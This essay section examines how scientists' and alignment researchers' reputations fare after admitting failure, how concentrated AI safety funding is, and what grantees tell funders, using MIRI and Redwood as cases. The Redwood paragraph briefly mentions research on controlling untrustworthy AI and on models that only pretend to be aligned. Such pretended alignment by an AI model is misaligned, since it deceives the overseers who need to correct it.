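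### How people rate scientists who admit they were wrong

Experiments with invented cases can compare admitting an error with denying it, and so test whether an admission causes what follows, which surveys can't do. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, recruited 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists. Each read that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had blogged about it. Some imagined that the finding was their own, and others that it was somebody else's. In half the cases the original scientist then wrote online that they had probably been wrong, and in the other half that they still thought the effect was real.

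Participants rated the harm to a scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5. They expected more harm when they imagined being the scientist (2.87) than when they judged someone else (2.24). They also judged another scientist less harshly for admitting the error (2.09) than for refusing to (2.38). When they imagined their own case, admitting the error made almost no difference to the harm they expected (2.85, against 2.90 for refusing).

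These scientists overestimated the damage from a failed replication, but there is little sign that they expected admitting error to make it worse. Given this, Fetterman and Sassenberg found it curious that scientists don't admit errors more often. The size of the overestimate is uncertain because participants who imagined their own failed replication predicted how other scientists would react, while the rest said how they themselves would react to someone else's. Some of the second group may have overestimated how forgiving they would be.

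Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a fictional researcher who had published an interesting result. The participants then rated the researcher again after learning what happened next. The table gives some of the changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

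| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on to other questions without following up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing their own failure raised researchers' perceived ability as much as being proved right did, and raised their perceived ethics more. When someone else failed to replicate a result, the original researcher's ratings still rose above their starting point if the researcher agreed that the result might be wrong, but fell if the researcher criticised the replication.

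A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, except that they were more forgiving of someone who simply moved on. This matters for alignment, where several agendas have ended that way. The public disapproves of it most, but a researcher's peers, who have more influence over jobs and grants, mind it less.

The psychologists also compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. They thought the first was the better and more ethical scientist, but that the second was more likely to get and keep a job. A psychologist who believes this might admire a candid colleague and still hire someone with more exciting results, so ratings of imaginary people are a poor guide to hiring decisions.

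*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a 2022 study, interprets the two experiments less optimistically. It notes that scientists clearly worry about failed replications, and that the work by Ebersole and colleagues gives them some reason to, since a researcher's ratings could drop after one. The data are compatible with both interpretations. A failure can hurt a scientist's reputation, even if less than the scientist expects, and the response afterwards can undo some of the harm.

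### Careers after a retraction

A retraction is a formal notice that a published paper should no longer count as part of the scientific record. Because journals date and publish these notices, economists can compare how other scientists treated the authors before and after a retraction.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) covers 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors. It compares each earlier paper with others that had collected citations at nearly the same rate until the retraction. The earlier work received 6.9% fewer citations a year on average, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more, when the authors had not reported the error themselves, but there was no statistically significant loss when they had. The retracted papers eventually lost more than 80% of their citations in both cases, so other scientists abandoned the claims regardless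 of who reported the error, but lost trust in the authors only when somebody else had to expose it.

The study by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence that admitting an error protects a researcher's reputation, but it doesn't prove it. They acknowledge that people may report their more innocent errors and hide the worse ones. Only 22% of the retractions in their database were self-reported.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared retractions for honest mistakes with retractions for misconduct. In one honest mistake, researchers analysed a butterfly's genes thinking they were a dragonfly's. The study followed 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had papers retracted and 759 similar colleagues who did not. It counted citations only to earlier work in other subfields, so that a drop would reflect on the scientist rather than the topic.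 Citations fell by 17.6% after misconduct and by 8.2% after an honest mistake. Misconduct hurt eminent scientists more than ordinary ones, but there was no evidence that honest mistakes did.

The 8.2% figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, which found no loss, because the two studies sorted retractions differently and somebody else may still discover an honest mistake. Coming forward first may therefore help even people who did nothing dishonest, although neither study isolated that effect.

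Azoulay and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of how readers learn. Suppose readers think there is a probability p that a scientist is reliable, and that unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability becomes:

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

If a scientist's reputation p starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.28 when α is 6, but only to 0.66 when α is 1.2. Misconduct has a high α because readers think careful, honest people rarely commit it, whereas anyone can mistake one insect for another.

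By contrast, the later study *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (2025) detected no significant loss of citations after accusations of scientific misconduct, even for retracted papers. Its estimated effects on citations were negative, though, so it may have missed a real loss.

Citations are also a narrow measure, because a scientist's old papers can still be cited after the scientist has lost a job. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, looked at who kept publishing. Among retracted authors who had stopped by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many scientists stop after a paper or two anyway, so the researchers matched 2,743 of the retracted authors with similar scientists who had no retraction. The retracted authors left earlier. The risk of leaving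 was highest for people within three years of their first paper, and authors tended to leave sooner when the retraction attracted more attention online. Those whose papers contained a mistake were less likely to leave around the time of the retraction than those involved in misconduct or plagiarism.

The authors who stayed after a retraction went on to have more collaborators than the matched authors they were compared with. Memon and colleagues suggest that withdrawing one's own paper might signal integrity and so attract collaborators. But the same gain appeared when journals had led the retraction, and even after misconduct, so integrity is probably not the main explanation. Perhaps those who stayed already had the strongest networks or the most determination.

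### What carries over to alignment research

When alignment researchers admit failure, they are usually saying that an idea didn't work, not retracting a false claim. Ideas fail all the time for good researchers in a field this young, so in the model above α is close to 1 and their reputations should hardly suffer. But readers can reason this way only if they can tell a reasonable bet from poor judgement. Soares left the cause of MIRI's failure open, so readers had to choose their own value of α. A researcher who made a sensible bet therefore gains by explaining why it failed.

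Most alignment research also has no equivalent of a retraction notice, which makes an admission easier to miss. *Self-correction in science*, a 2022 study, reports that a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. Rohrer and colleagues describe a German newspaper that cited a finding about noble-sounding surnames years after its authors had corrected it. Redwood's note on its original post about the injury classifier was therefore useful, because people who find the old claim also find the correction.

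An admission of error can affect many more people when a whole agenda rests on the failed idea. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012), in *Retractions*, examined more than 1,100 retractions and found that closely related papers lost 5–10% of their citations, and that the loss lasted. In biomedicine, those losses are spread across many laboratories. An alignment agenda may support only a handful of people, who could lose their funding because one of them admitted a failure. A third of the scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence survey who had stayed silent worried about their co-authors' feelings, and researchers have a stronger reason to hesitate when their co-authors' jobs are at stake.

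Sometimes, though, the most valuable thing a result can do is end a line of work. In Springer Nature's survey, a materials scientist described publishing evidence that one area of coal research existed only because of false positives. Work in the area practically stopped. Few people cited the paper because hardly anyone still worked in the area, but its author gained a reputation as careful and trustworthy. Studies that measure careers by citations would miss most of that benefit.

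The size of the field may matter as much. Of the retracted papers that Memon and colleagues studied, 64% never received any online attention. An alignment researcher can't count on going unnoticed, because the few hundred people who might read a self-assessment include most of those who could offer the next job or grant. But they may also know the researcher well enough to recognise an honest mistake, which strangers rating an invented scientist can't do. None of these studies shows which effect is stronger.

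If alignment resembles the sciences in these studies, a junior researcher risks more than a team's leader by publishing a failure, so the leader should sign the admission.

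## Dependence on one large funder, and what grantees say about speaking freely

An alignment researcher who loses a grant after admitting a failure may have few other funders to ask, because most philanthropic money for AI safety passes through Coefficient Giving. Some people who depend on that money, or work near people who do, say it makes them careful in public, but hardly any of them mention admitting their own mistakes.

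### How much of the money comes from one place

Manifund, a platform for mostly small grants, keeps a running bulletin of AI safety funders. Its 2026 estimates, in millions of dollars, are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
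| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Both percentages are rough. For example, Manifund estimated Longview's 2026 figure by taking the $177 million that a running total on Longview's website grew by in half a year and doubling it. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving omits any grants it didn't publish. Some money appears twice, because one funder on the list may give to another. The table also leaves out government funding and AI companies' in-house research, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety is smaller.

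The $1 billion forecast is the most doubtful number. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for AI safety and everything else it funds. If AI safety gets less than $780 million of that, Coefficient Giving's share of the table's total drops below half.

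Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this concentration. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its old name, it described itself and its main donor as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and invited others to correct its blind spots. As one example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was now catching up. The article was an appeal to rich donors, so its staff had a reason to stress the need for more funders, but they could have made the appeal without mentioning the delay.

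The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so a grantee may have to satisfy both the staff who recommend a grant and the couple who fund it. In late 2024 Oliver Habryka guessed that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its grants for AI governance and policy, disputed the figure, particularly for his own team. The balance has since shifted. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the money it directed from other donors more than doubled in 2025.

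### Why a funder's share of the field can mislead

Even when one funder dominates a field, some researchers can get most of their money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, while Manifund made 234, averaging about $26,000. An independent researcher may get a whole year's income from Manifund without receiving anything from Coefficient Giving.

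Larger groups can choose to limit their dependence on one funder. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source. A group that sets its limit at half can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it receives from someone else, which in effect matches outside donors' gifts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has several large backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among them.

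Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposed in 2026 that a better test is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the current one withdrew. He thinks that for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, no one could. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's estimates for 2025 support this for every funder except Longview, which gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving. Its estimates for 2026 put Longview at about a third of Coefficient Giving's total and the OpenAI Foundation at a quarter, so the gap is narrowing. Lewars acknowledges that he runs his own fund and would gain if donors spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

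Having several funders also protects a group less if they all lose money at the same time. TNW points out that the next wave of donations depends on the value of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were also heavily exposed to AI. A group with five funders could then lose several at once and would have more reason not to upset the rest.

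### Criticising the funder

People who discuss openness in this field tend not to distinguish between criticising a funder, disagreeing with ideas the funder likes, and admitting that one's own work failed. Most of the testimony is about the first two.

Lewars writes that he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This shows how much the funder influences their plans, but it isn't evidence that anyone hid anything, since any business with one big customer asks what that customer will think.

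A commenter on the EA Forum who had worked as a funder argued that a grantee with one main funder has a reason to cater to it and keep quiet about its mistakes. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism better than almost any other foundation, but that people were still intimidated. As an example, they cited Open Philanthropy's $70 million grant to the Gates Foundation, which had a $55 billion endowment. They said the grant may have been sensible, but they hadn't seen anyone ask about it, and the only criticism they had seen of the programme behind it came from a funder who didn't need Open Philanthropy's money. They added that even anonymous surveys don't solve this, because a specific complaint usually reveals which grant the critic means, and therefore who the critic is. The problem is worse for public self-assessments, since nobody can explain what went wrong in their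 own work and stay anonymous.

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Habryka, whose organisation had lost funding, called the new policy a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" and wrote that he hadn't intended it. He was relying on Habryka's impression of how people who worked at Open Philanthropy felt, so his remark is better evidence of how the grantmaker's staff felt than of whether the researchers it paid were afraid.

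Moskovitz also wrote there that he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise", and would rather leave some good projects unfunded than go on like that. This may matter more for self-assessments, because a donor who feels answerable for what grantees do may mind a public failure more than a private one. That is my inference, as he was talking about controversial causes, not failed research.

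Habryka made a fuller case in a 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that a project now had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". In the earlier argument with Muehlhauser, Habryka had guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could easily affect a grant, while criticism of Open Philanthropy's staff mattered much less. Habryka is well informed but has a grievance. He has already lost much of this funding, so he can speak more freely than people who still have it.

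Muehlhauser replied to critics in general that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy rejected somebody were wrong. It turns down the great majority of what it sees, often because another funder would be a better fit. This is a useful warning, because critics who are then denied a grant will naturally connect the rejection to their criticism. It also means that outsiders can't tell when criticism really was the reason.

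### Disagreeing with ideas the funder likes

Muehlhauser's best evidence is his statement that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. If he is right, the organisation can't have been enforcing a simple party line. But outsiders can't check whether disagreement lowered other applicants' chances, because they would also need to see the rejected applications.

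An anonymous group called ConcernedEAs argued in early 2023 that researchers censor themselves. It said effective altruists welcome shallow criticism, which suggests small technical adjustments in the movement's own language, but resist deep criticism, which attacks prominent people or calls for large changes. The group thought funding was the main reason people kept deep criticism to themselves, and that grantmakers' assurances couldn't fix this. It wrote that it was rational to drop a promising project if a funder might read it as a deep critique.

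Their best example was an essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned of the ethical and political risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed soon afterwards. The author used a pseudonym because they feared for their career, and the essay didn't win a prize. It deserved more attention, but the story is evidence that the author was afraid, not that a funder punished anyone.

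In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the dominant approach to studying existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because the scholars expected it to offend important funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. In the discussion that followed, one of the two wrote that the scholars' arguments had been unconvincing, and that their own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

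If that is right, people who have misjudged the funder can stifle criticism. The senior scholars had influence over younger researchers' jobs and money, and they acted on what they imagined Open Philanthropy wanted. Its staff could have welcomed criticism without the younger researchers ever finding out. A director who is nervous about the funder's reaction could likewise discourage a junior researcher from publishing a failure.

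Someone about to start a job at Open Philanthropy replied to Cremer and Kemp that it had kept funding one of the two institutes where they worked and, as far as its grants database showed, had never funded the other, so it had no grant there to cut. This person had searched at length for a clear case of retaliation and hadn't found one. Other sceptics tried to explain how fear could spread without such a case. One suggested that each anonymous critic makes retaliation look more likely, which leads the next critic to post anonymously too. Another pointed out that people sympathise more with a fear of losing work than with a fear of looking odd, so critics with either fear will probably say they are afraid of losing work. That fits the survey of null results, in which scientists feared more harm from publishing than was reported by those who had done it.

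The clearest individual case in these discussions involves an employer's reaction to a critic's beliefs. The critic had thought fears about speaking freely were irrational until they applied for a job at an organisation devoted to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The organisation rejected them straight away because they weren't convinced of longtermism, as they had explained in a published critique. They bore no grudge, and an organisation may reasonably prefer staff who share its aims. But they concluded that speaking up has worse consequences than they had assumed, especially for people whose income comes from the movement.

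### Personal ties between funders and grantees

When grantees and grantmakers are friends, it is hard to tell whether a grantee withholds criticism out of ordinary tact or out of fear. Manifund estimates that the listed funders have about 110 full-time staff in total, about 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. A researcher who has spent a few years in the field may well know several of these people.

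An EA Forum user complained that the best-funded technical alignment organisations were all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for a grant. A respondent objected that the post listed only some of the organisations with large grants, and thought the clustering had a more innocent explanation. People who care about AI safety, the respondent said, move to Berkeley because others in the field are already there, and they get more done as a result. They then share offices, go to the same parties and, unless they make a special effort not to, may end up dating a grantmaker. The respondent doubted that adding grantmakers would help much, since the new ones would probably come from the same circle.

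Another commenter noted an institutional tie. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board, although there was no public record of an Open Philanthropy grant to the company.

These ties probably both help and hurt candor. A grantmaker who is often in the same office will hear early that a project is going badly, so the team has less to gain by hiding it, as in Berg and colleagues' escalation experiments. But once the grantmaker knows, the team may feel it has done its duty and never write about the problems for the rest of the field. A public account could also embarrass a friend who argued for the grant.

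### Admitting one's own failure

None of these people describes a grantee who lost funding, or feared losing it, for writing that its own research had failed. Conjecture's leaders came closest when they admitted polishing papers to impress funders, but their admission doesn't show what happens to people who don't look successful.

A funder's assurance that it won't retaliate against critics doesn't protect researchers who admit that their own work failed. Criticism of Coefficient Giving's strategy has no bearing on the quality of the critic's research, so a fair-minded grantmaker can set it aside. But the same grantmaker ought to consider an admission of failure when deciding whether to renew a grant, and could end the grant without breaking any promise not to retaliate. Fear of admitting failure may therefore be more reasonable than fear of criticising a funder, even though an admission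 insults nobody and could save the funder money.

A funder can reduce this pressure by judging the person and the project separately. It might stop paying for a lie detector that doesn't work but still pay the people who discovered the problem to work on something else. The hundreds of dissenters Muehlhauser mentions aren't evidence of whether Open Philanthropy did that.

The three acts can also overlap. If a funder has funded ten groups working on one idea and the best group announces that the idea is hopeless, that group has admitted a failure, criticised a favourite idea and called the other nine grants into question.

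### MIRI's funding before and after 2020

MIRI is a good case to examine because one funder supplied most of its money when it declared its main research programme largely a failure. These are the largest gifts it is known to have received from Open Philanthropy before that, and the main ones it announced afterwards:

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $0.5 million |
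| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65 million over two years |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |
| *December 2020* | *MIRI admits failure* | |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million, spread over five years |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $4.4 million |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors, with matching funds | $3.4 million |
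| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million |

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was $7,703,750. Its grant page says a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, but doesn't give the grant as a share of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2020) added about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant and calculated that the total came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

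MIRI published its admission eight months after announcing the grant. It could still count on about a year of that support, but a renewal wasn't guaranteed. If MIRI had wanted one for 2022, it would have had to ask a funder that could read the words "largely failed" on MIRI's website.

Within five months of admitting failure, MIRI had replaced much of the money from its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, and had much less need to ask it for more. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous investor's gift was limited to $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. That gift and Buterin's came to almost $20 million, more than the $14.6 million total of Open Philanthropy's four grants.

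The admission probably had little to do with the gifts. Each donor had already given MIRI more than $1 million in earlier years, and both gave in cryptocurrency during a boom. MIRI has said that it tends to do well from cryptocurrency donors when prices are high. The gifts show that two existing supporters were willing to give again after the admission, but not that either of them admired it or had read it.

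Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have made another general grant to MIRI after 2020. This could be a case of a funder punishing candor, but several other explanations also fit. MIRI had plenty of money, it had scaled back the research that earlier grants had supported, and it later turned to campaigning against the development of superintelligent AI. Good Ventures was also narrowing what it would fund. In 2026 Moskovitz, whose wealth had also been behind the earlier grants, gave MIRI $10 million in support of different work, more than the $8 million MIRI had expected to spend that year.

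The admission may also have come as little surprise to Open Philanthropy, which wrote that it had made its 2016 grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it recalled that it had been unconvinced by the approach and had found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. By 2020 it was giving fifteen times as much as in 2016 and still saw the basic pros and cons similarly. A funder that already expects a good chance of failure has less reason to react when it happens. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 appeal, an employee told donors to expect "lots of stuff that doesn't pan out and the occasional home run".

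Redwood Research is a second case. In 2022 it announced that its injury classifier had fallen well short of its aim, and in November 2025, TNW reports, Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million. The grant came three years later and was for different research, on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy and on models that only pretend to be aligned. The two cases show that a public failure doesn't always rule out later money from the field's largest funder, but they don't show whether either group would have received more, or received it sooner, by saying nothing.

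MIRI was also twenty years old, with famous founders and wealthy supporters. A small group with one funder, no reserves and a grant due for renewal soon would better test whether dependence on a funder discourages candor, but such a group is also the least likely to publish an admission of failure.

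## What grantees tell their funders and what becomes public

A group that never publicly admits a failure may still have told its funder about it. Many foundations require a grant report on how the grantee spent the money and what came of the work. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety usually ask for something less formal, and most of what grantees tell them stays private.

### How a report affects renewal

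At Coefficient Giving, the investigator who recommended a grant usually also follows up on it. According to the funder's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator commonly gets in touch every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress, difficulties and any doubts from the original investigation. Some grants, especially small ones, involve no check-ins, and by default nobody has to write a formal report.

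The law requires written reports from some grantees, including individuals and many organisations outside the United States, but these hardly affect renewal. Some Coefficient Giving grantees send reports to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays out certain grants. Coefficient Giving explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that these reports serve only the foundation's legal compliance. Coefficient Giving's staff typically don't see them, and the funder encourages grantees to spend "minimal time" on them.

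The check-ins matter much more. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, wrote that what staff learn from them plays a "central part" in renewal decisions. When a grant comes up for renewal, investigators also score the predictions they made when they first recommended it, so the funder often has a standard set before the results came in, which readers of a self-assessment lack. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, had expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant, but Davis announced that it no longer planned to and would give priority to publishing unusually clear or important lessons.

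Davis's reason was that Open Philanthropy makes risky grants in the hope of a few large successes. If a project with a 50% chance of working fails, the funder has learned little about its own judgement or the grantee's, but it may still end the funding. One grantee, Protect the People, helped 58 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, against a goal of 150. Although Open Philanthropy didn't blame the grantee, it didn't renew the grant, largely because it concluded that American farmers were less interested than it had expected and that the visa process was too cumbersome.

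Coefficient Giving seems to have published more detail about renewals in its farm animal programme than in its AI programme. According to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the farm animal programme asks grantees applying for renewal for a budget, new goals and a list of their "top accomplishments", with evidence of progress toward the old goals. It doesn't ask for a list of what went wrong, although an investigator follows up with questions. When the programme decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same level, so grantees risk less by reporting bad news.

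### What each funder asks for and publishes

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has given mostly small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. Its rules differ considerably from those of the other three funders in the table.

| Funder | What grantees report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Usually a call or form every six months | The purpose of most grants and the reasons for them, but few results |
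| Long-Term Future Fund | Private reviews, at least around 2021 | The fund's reasons for a grant, unless the grantee objects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Nothing to the fund itself | The grants it recommends |
| Manifund | Results and major changes of plan | Names, sums, reasons and grantees' reports |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, which other bodies pay out. Those bodies may ask for a report, but the fund generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute is stricter, and expects the researchers it funds to attend regular meetings and report progress against financial and other measures, on terms set out in the grant agreement.

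The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) explains its grants when it makes them, so its public reports describe what it hopes the grants will achieve rather than their results. It also shows each report to the grantee before publishing it, according to its *May 2021* (2021) report. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, later let grantees refuse a public report, though it warned established organisations that refusing might slightly reduce their chance of a grant.

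*Long-Term Future Fund*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that 2 of 34 Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grantees refused public reporting of their grants in the second half of 2021. A later report with the same title, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, counts 13 refusals in the 11 months to March 2024, plus 25 grantees who wanted to be anonymous. These 38 grantees received about $1.3 million in total. The later period was longer, so refusals may not have become much more common, and people can have good reasons for wanting privacy. But outsiders can't ask an unnamed grantee how the project went. The LTFF is now closing, and EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announces its replacement.

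### Manifund's public record

Manifund gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. It publishes who gave the money, who received it and why, and it refers people to other funders if their grants are unsuitable for publication. Its grantees may therefore worry less about exposure than most.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. It includes the regrantors' reasons but not the results. To find the results, a reader has to open each project's page and look for a final report, which has a heading for results and major changes from the proposal. Someone who read every page could count how many grantees name a failure.

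When Sean Peters applied for money to move into AI safety research, he described what failure would look like. *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* lists possible outcomes that include "I don't ship useful research or code" and a return to software engineering. Peters later reported that the grant, along with another from Manifund, had paid for the move and led to a new research nonprofit. Anyone can compare the forecast with the result, which is rarely possible with the self-assessments in earlier sections.

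Robert Long, who had received $7,200 to study AI consciousness, wrote in a final report that the grant was "absolutely clutch". His project succeeded and Manifund quoted him in a fundraising appeal, so his report is not evidence of how often grantees admit failure. Publicity is also more useful to people whose projects go well. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research group Timaeus, said that a public Manifund grant had helped the group raise money elsewhere, because other funders could see who was backing the work.

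### Sempere's evaluation of 23 grants

The best public estimate of how small grants turned out comes from an outsider. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the people whom the LTFF had funded in two rounds at least two years earlier. Not all of them worked on AI. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum briefly for each one, then judged the outcome against what one might have expected:

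| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30–40%, but in the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received about 41% of the money. If all six unclear grants also went well, those shares would rise to 74% of the grants and 76% of the money. The share of money would rise more because the unclear grants averaged $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest. A quick search is a poor way to find unpublished work, and when Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with little online presence, a few turned out to have produced something.

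Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere also assessed the grantees one by one in a private version, which some of the fund's managers found at least somewhat useful. Sempere decided against publishing it because a bad review might distress grantees or lead others to treat them poorly, even though most of the grantees had probably made a reasonable bet. The assessments were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do harm.

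These are good reasons, especially for a reviewer who hadn't interviewed most of the people concerned. But the two assessments Sempere did publish, of a maker of AI safety videos and a community centre in Moscow, were both favourable. Readers learned that six grants had disappointed, but not what the recipients had tried.

### Funders' own reviews since 2024

In 2025 Manifund published *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's review of some past grants. Richardson praised three and named three others that "maybe weren't a good fit". One of the praised grants was for the 2024 edition of Arb Research's catalogue of alignment agendas. Richardson reported that this edition had received about half as many upvotes as the previous one, and that a planned version for policymakers never appeared.

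Richardson was harder on these three:

- Epoch AI received $200,000 for a benchmark whose details were confidential. Richardson worried that it might help companies make AI more capable.
- The Center for AI Safety received $250,000 for a publishing platform from its own director, Dan Hendrycks, who was a regrantor. Richardson thought donors who wanted to support the centre could do so directly.
- SaferAI, which studies risk management, received $100,000. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its leaders' experience.

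None of this is a claim that a project had failed. Even so, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, added a note assuring readers that the grants weren't bad in themselves, and another note recorded Hendrycks's objection that the platform was only a couple of weeks old. If criticism this mild led to two notes, a funder that called a grantee's research a failure could expect a much more unpleasant argument.

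The following year, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reviewed only the platform's best grants, on the grounds that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its main example is the $143,000 that helped start Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting altogether. If money raised later is a good measure of value, this is a fair answer to a donor who asks whether the programme was worthwhile, but researchers can't learn from it which of the other projects failed or why.

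Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a review of how its alignment grants from 2024 to 2026 turned out. Outsiders have also been left to guess about an older and more controversial grant, the three-year one that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* (2022), a participant noticed that Open Philanthropy's database showed no later grants to OpenAI and guessed that the funder had been disappointed. Neel Nanda suggested instead that OpenAI had become a limited-profit company in 2019 and had much better sources of money.

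### How open other nonprofits are with foundations

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American nonprofit, surveyed 138 charity leaders and found that only 29% clearly understood how foundations used the information they required from charities, as ThinkAdvisor (2013) reported. People who don't know what a report is for may well be cautious and fill it with good news.

In another survey, 121 charity leaders from a panel of almost 300 responded, according to Buteau, then vice president of research at the Center for Effective Philanthropy. Only 52% thought their foundation funders were aware of the challenges they faced. The Center found that leaders who felt able to be open with funders were more likely to think so. The gap remains in a January report cited by Almeida (2026) in *Foundations Think They Are Helping. 93 Percent of Nonprofits Disagree*, where 93% of foundation leaders believed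 they understood their grantees' challenges well, while 54% of charity leaders agreed.

These opinions about a relationship don't show how many grantees hid a failed project. Alignment researchers may find it easier to talk to their funders, because those funders often know the field and the people in it. But they may have more to lose, since a typical charity in the 2013 survey got about 20% of its income from all foundations combined, while MIRI expected roughly 60% from Open Philanthropy alone in 2020.

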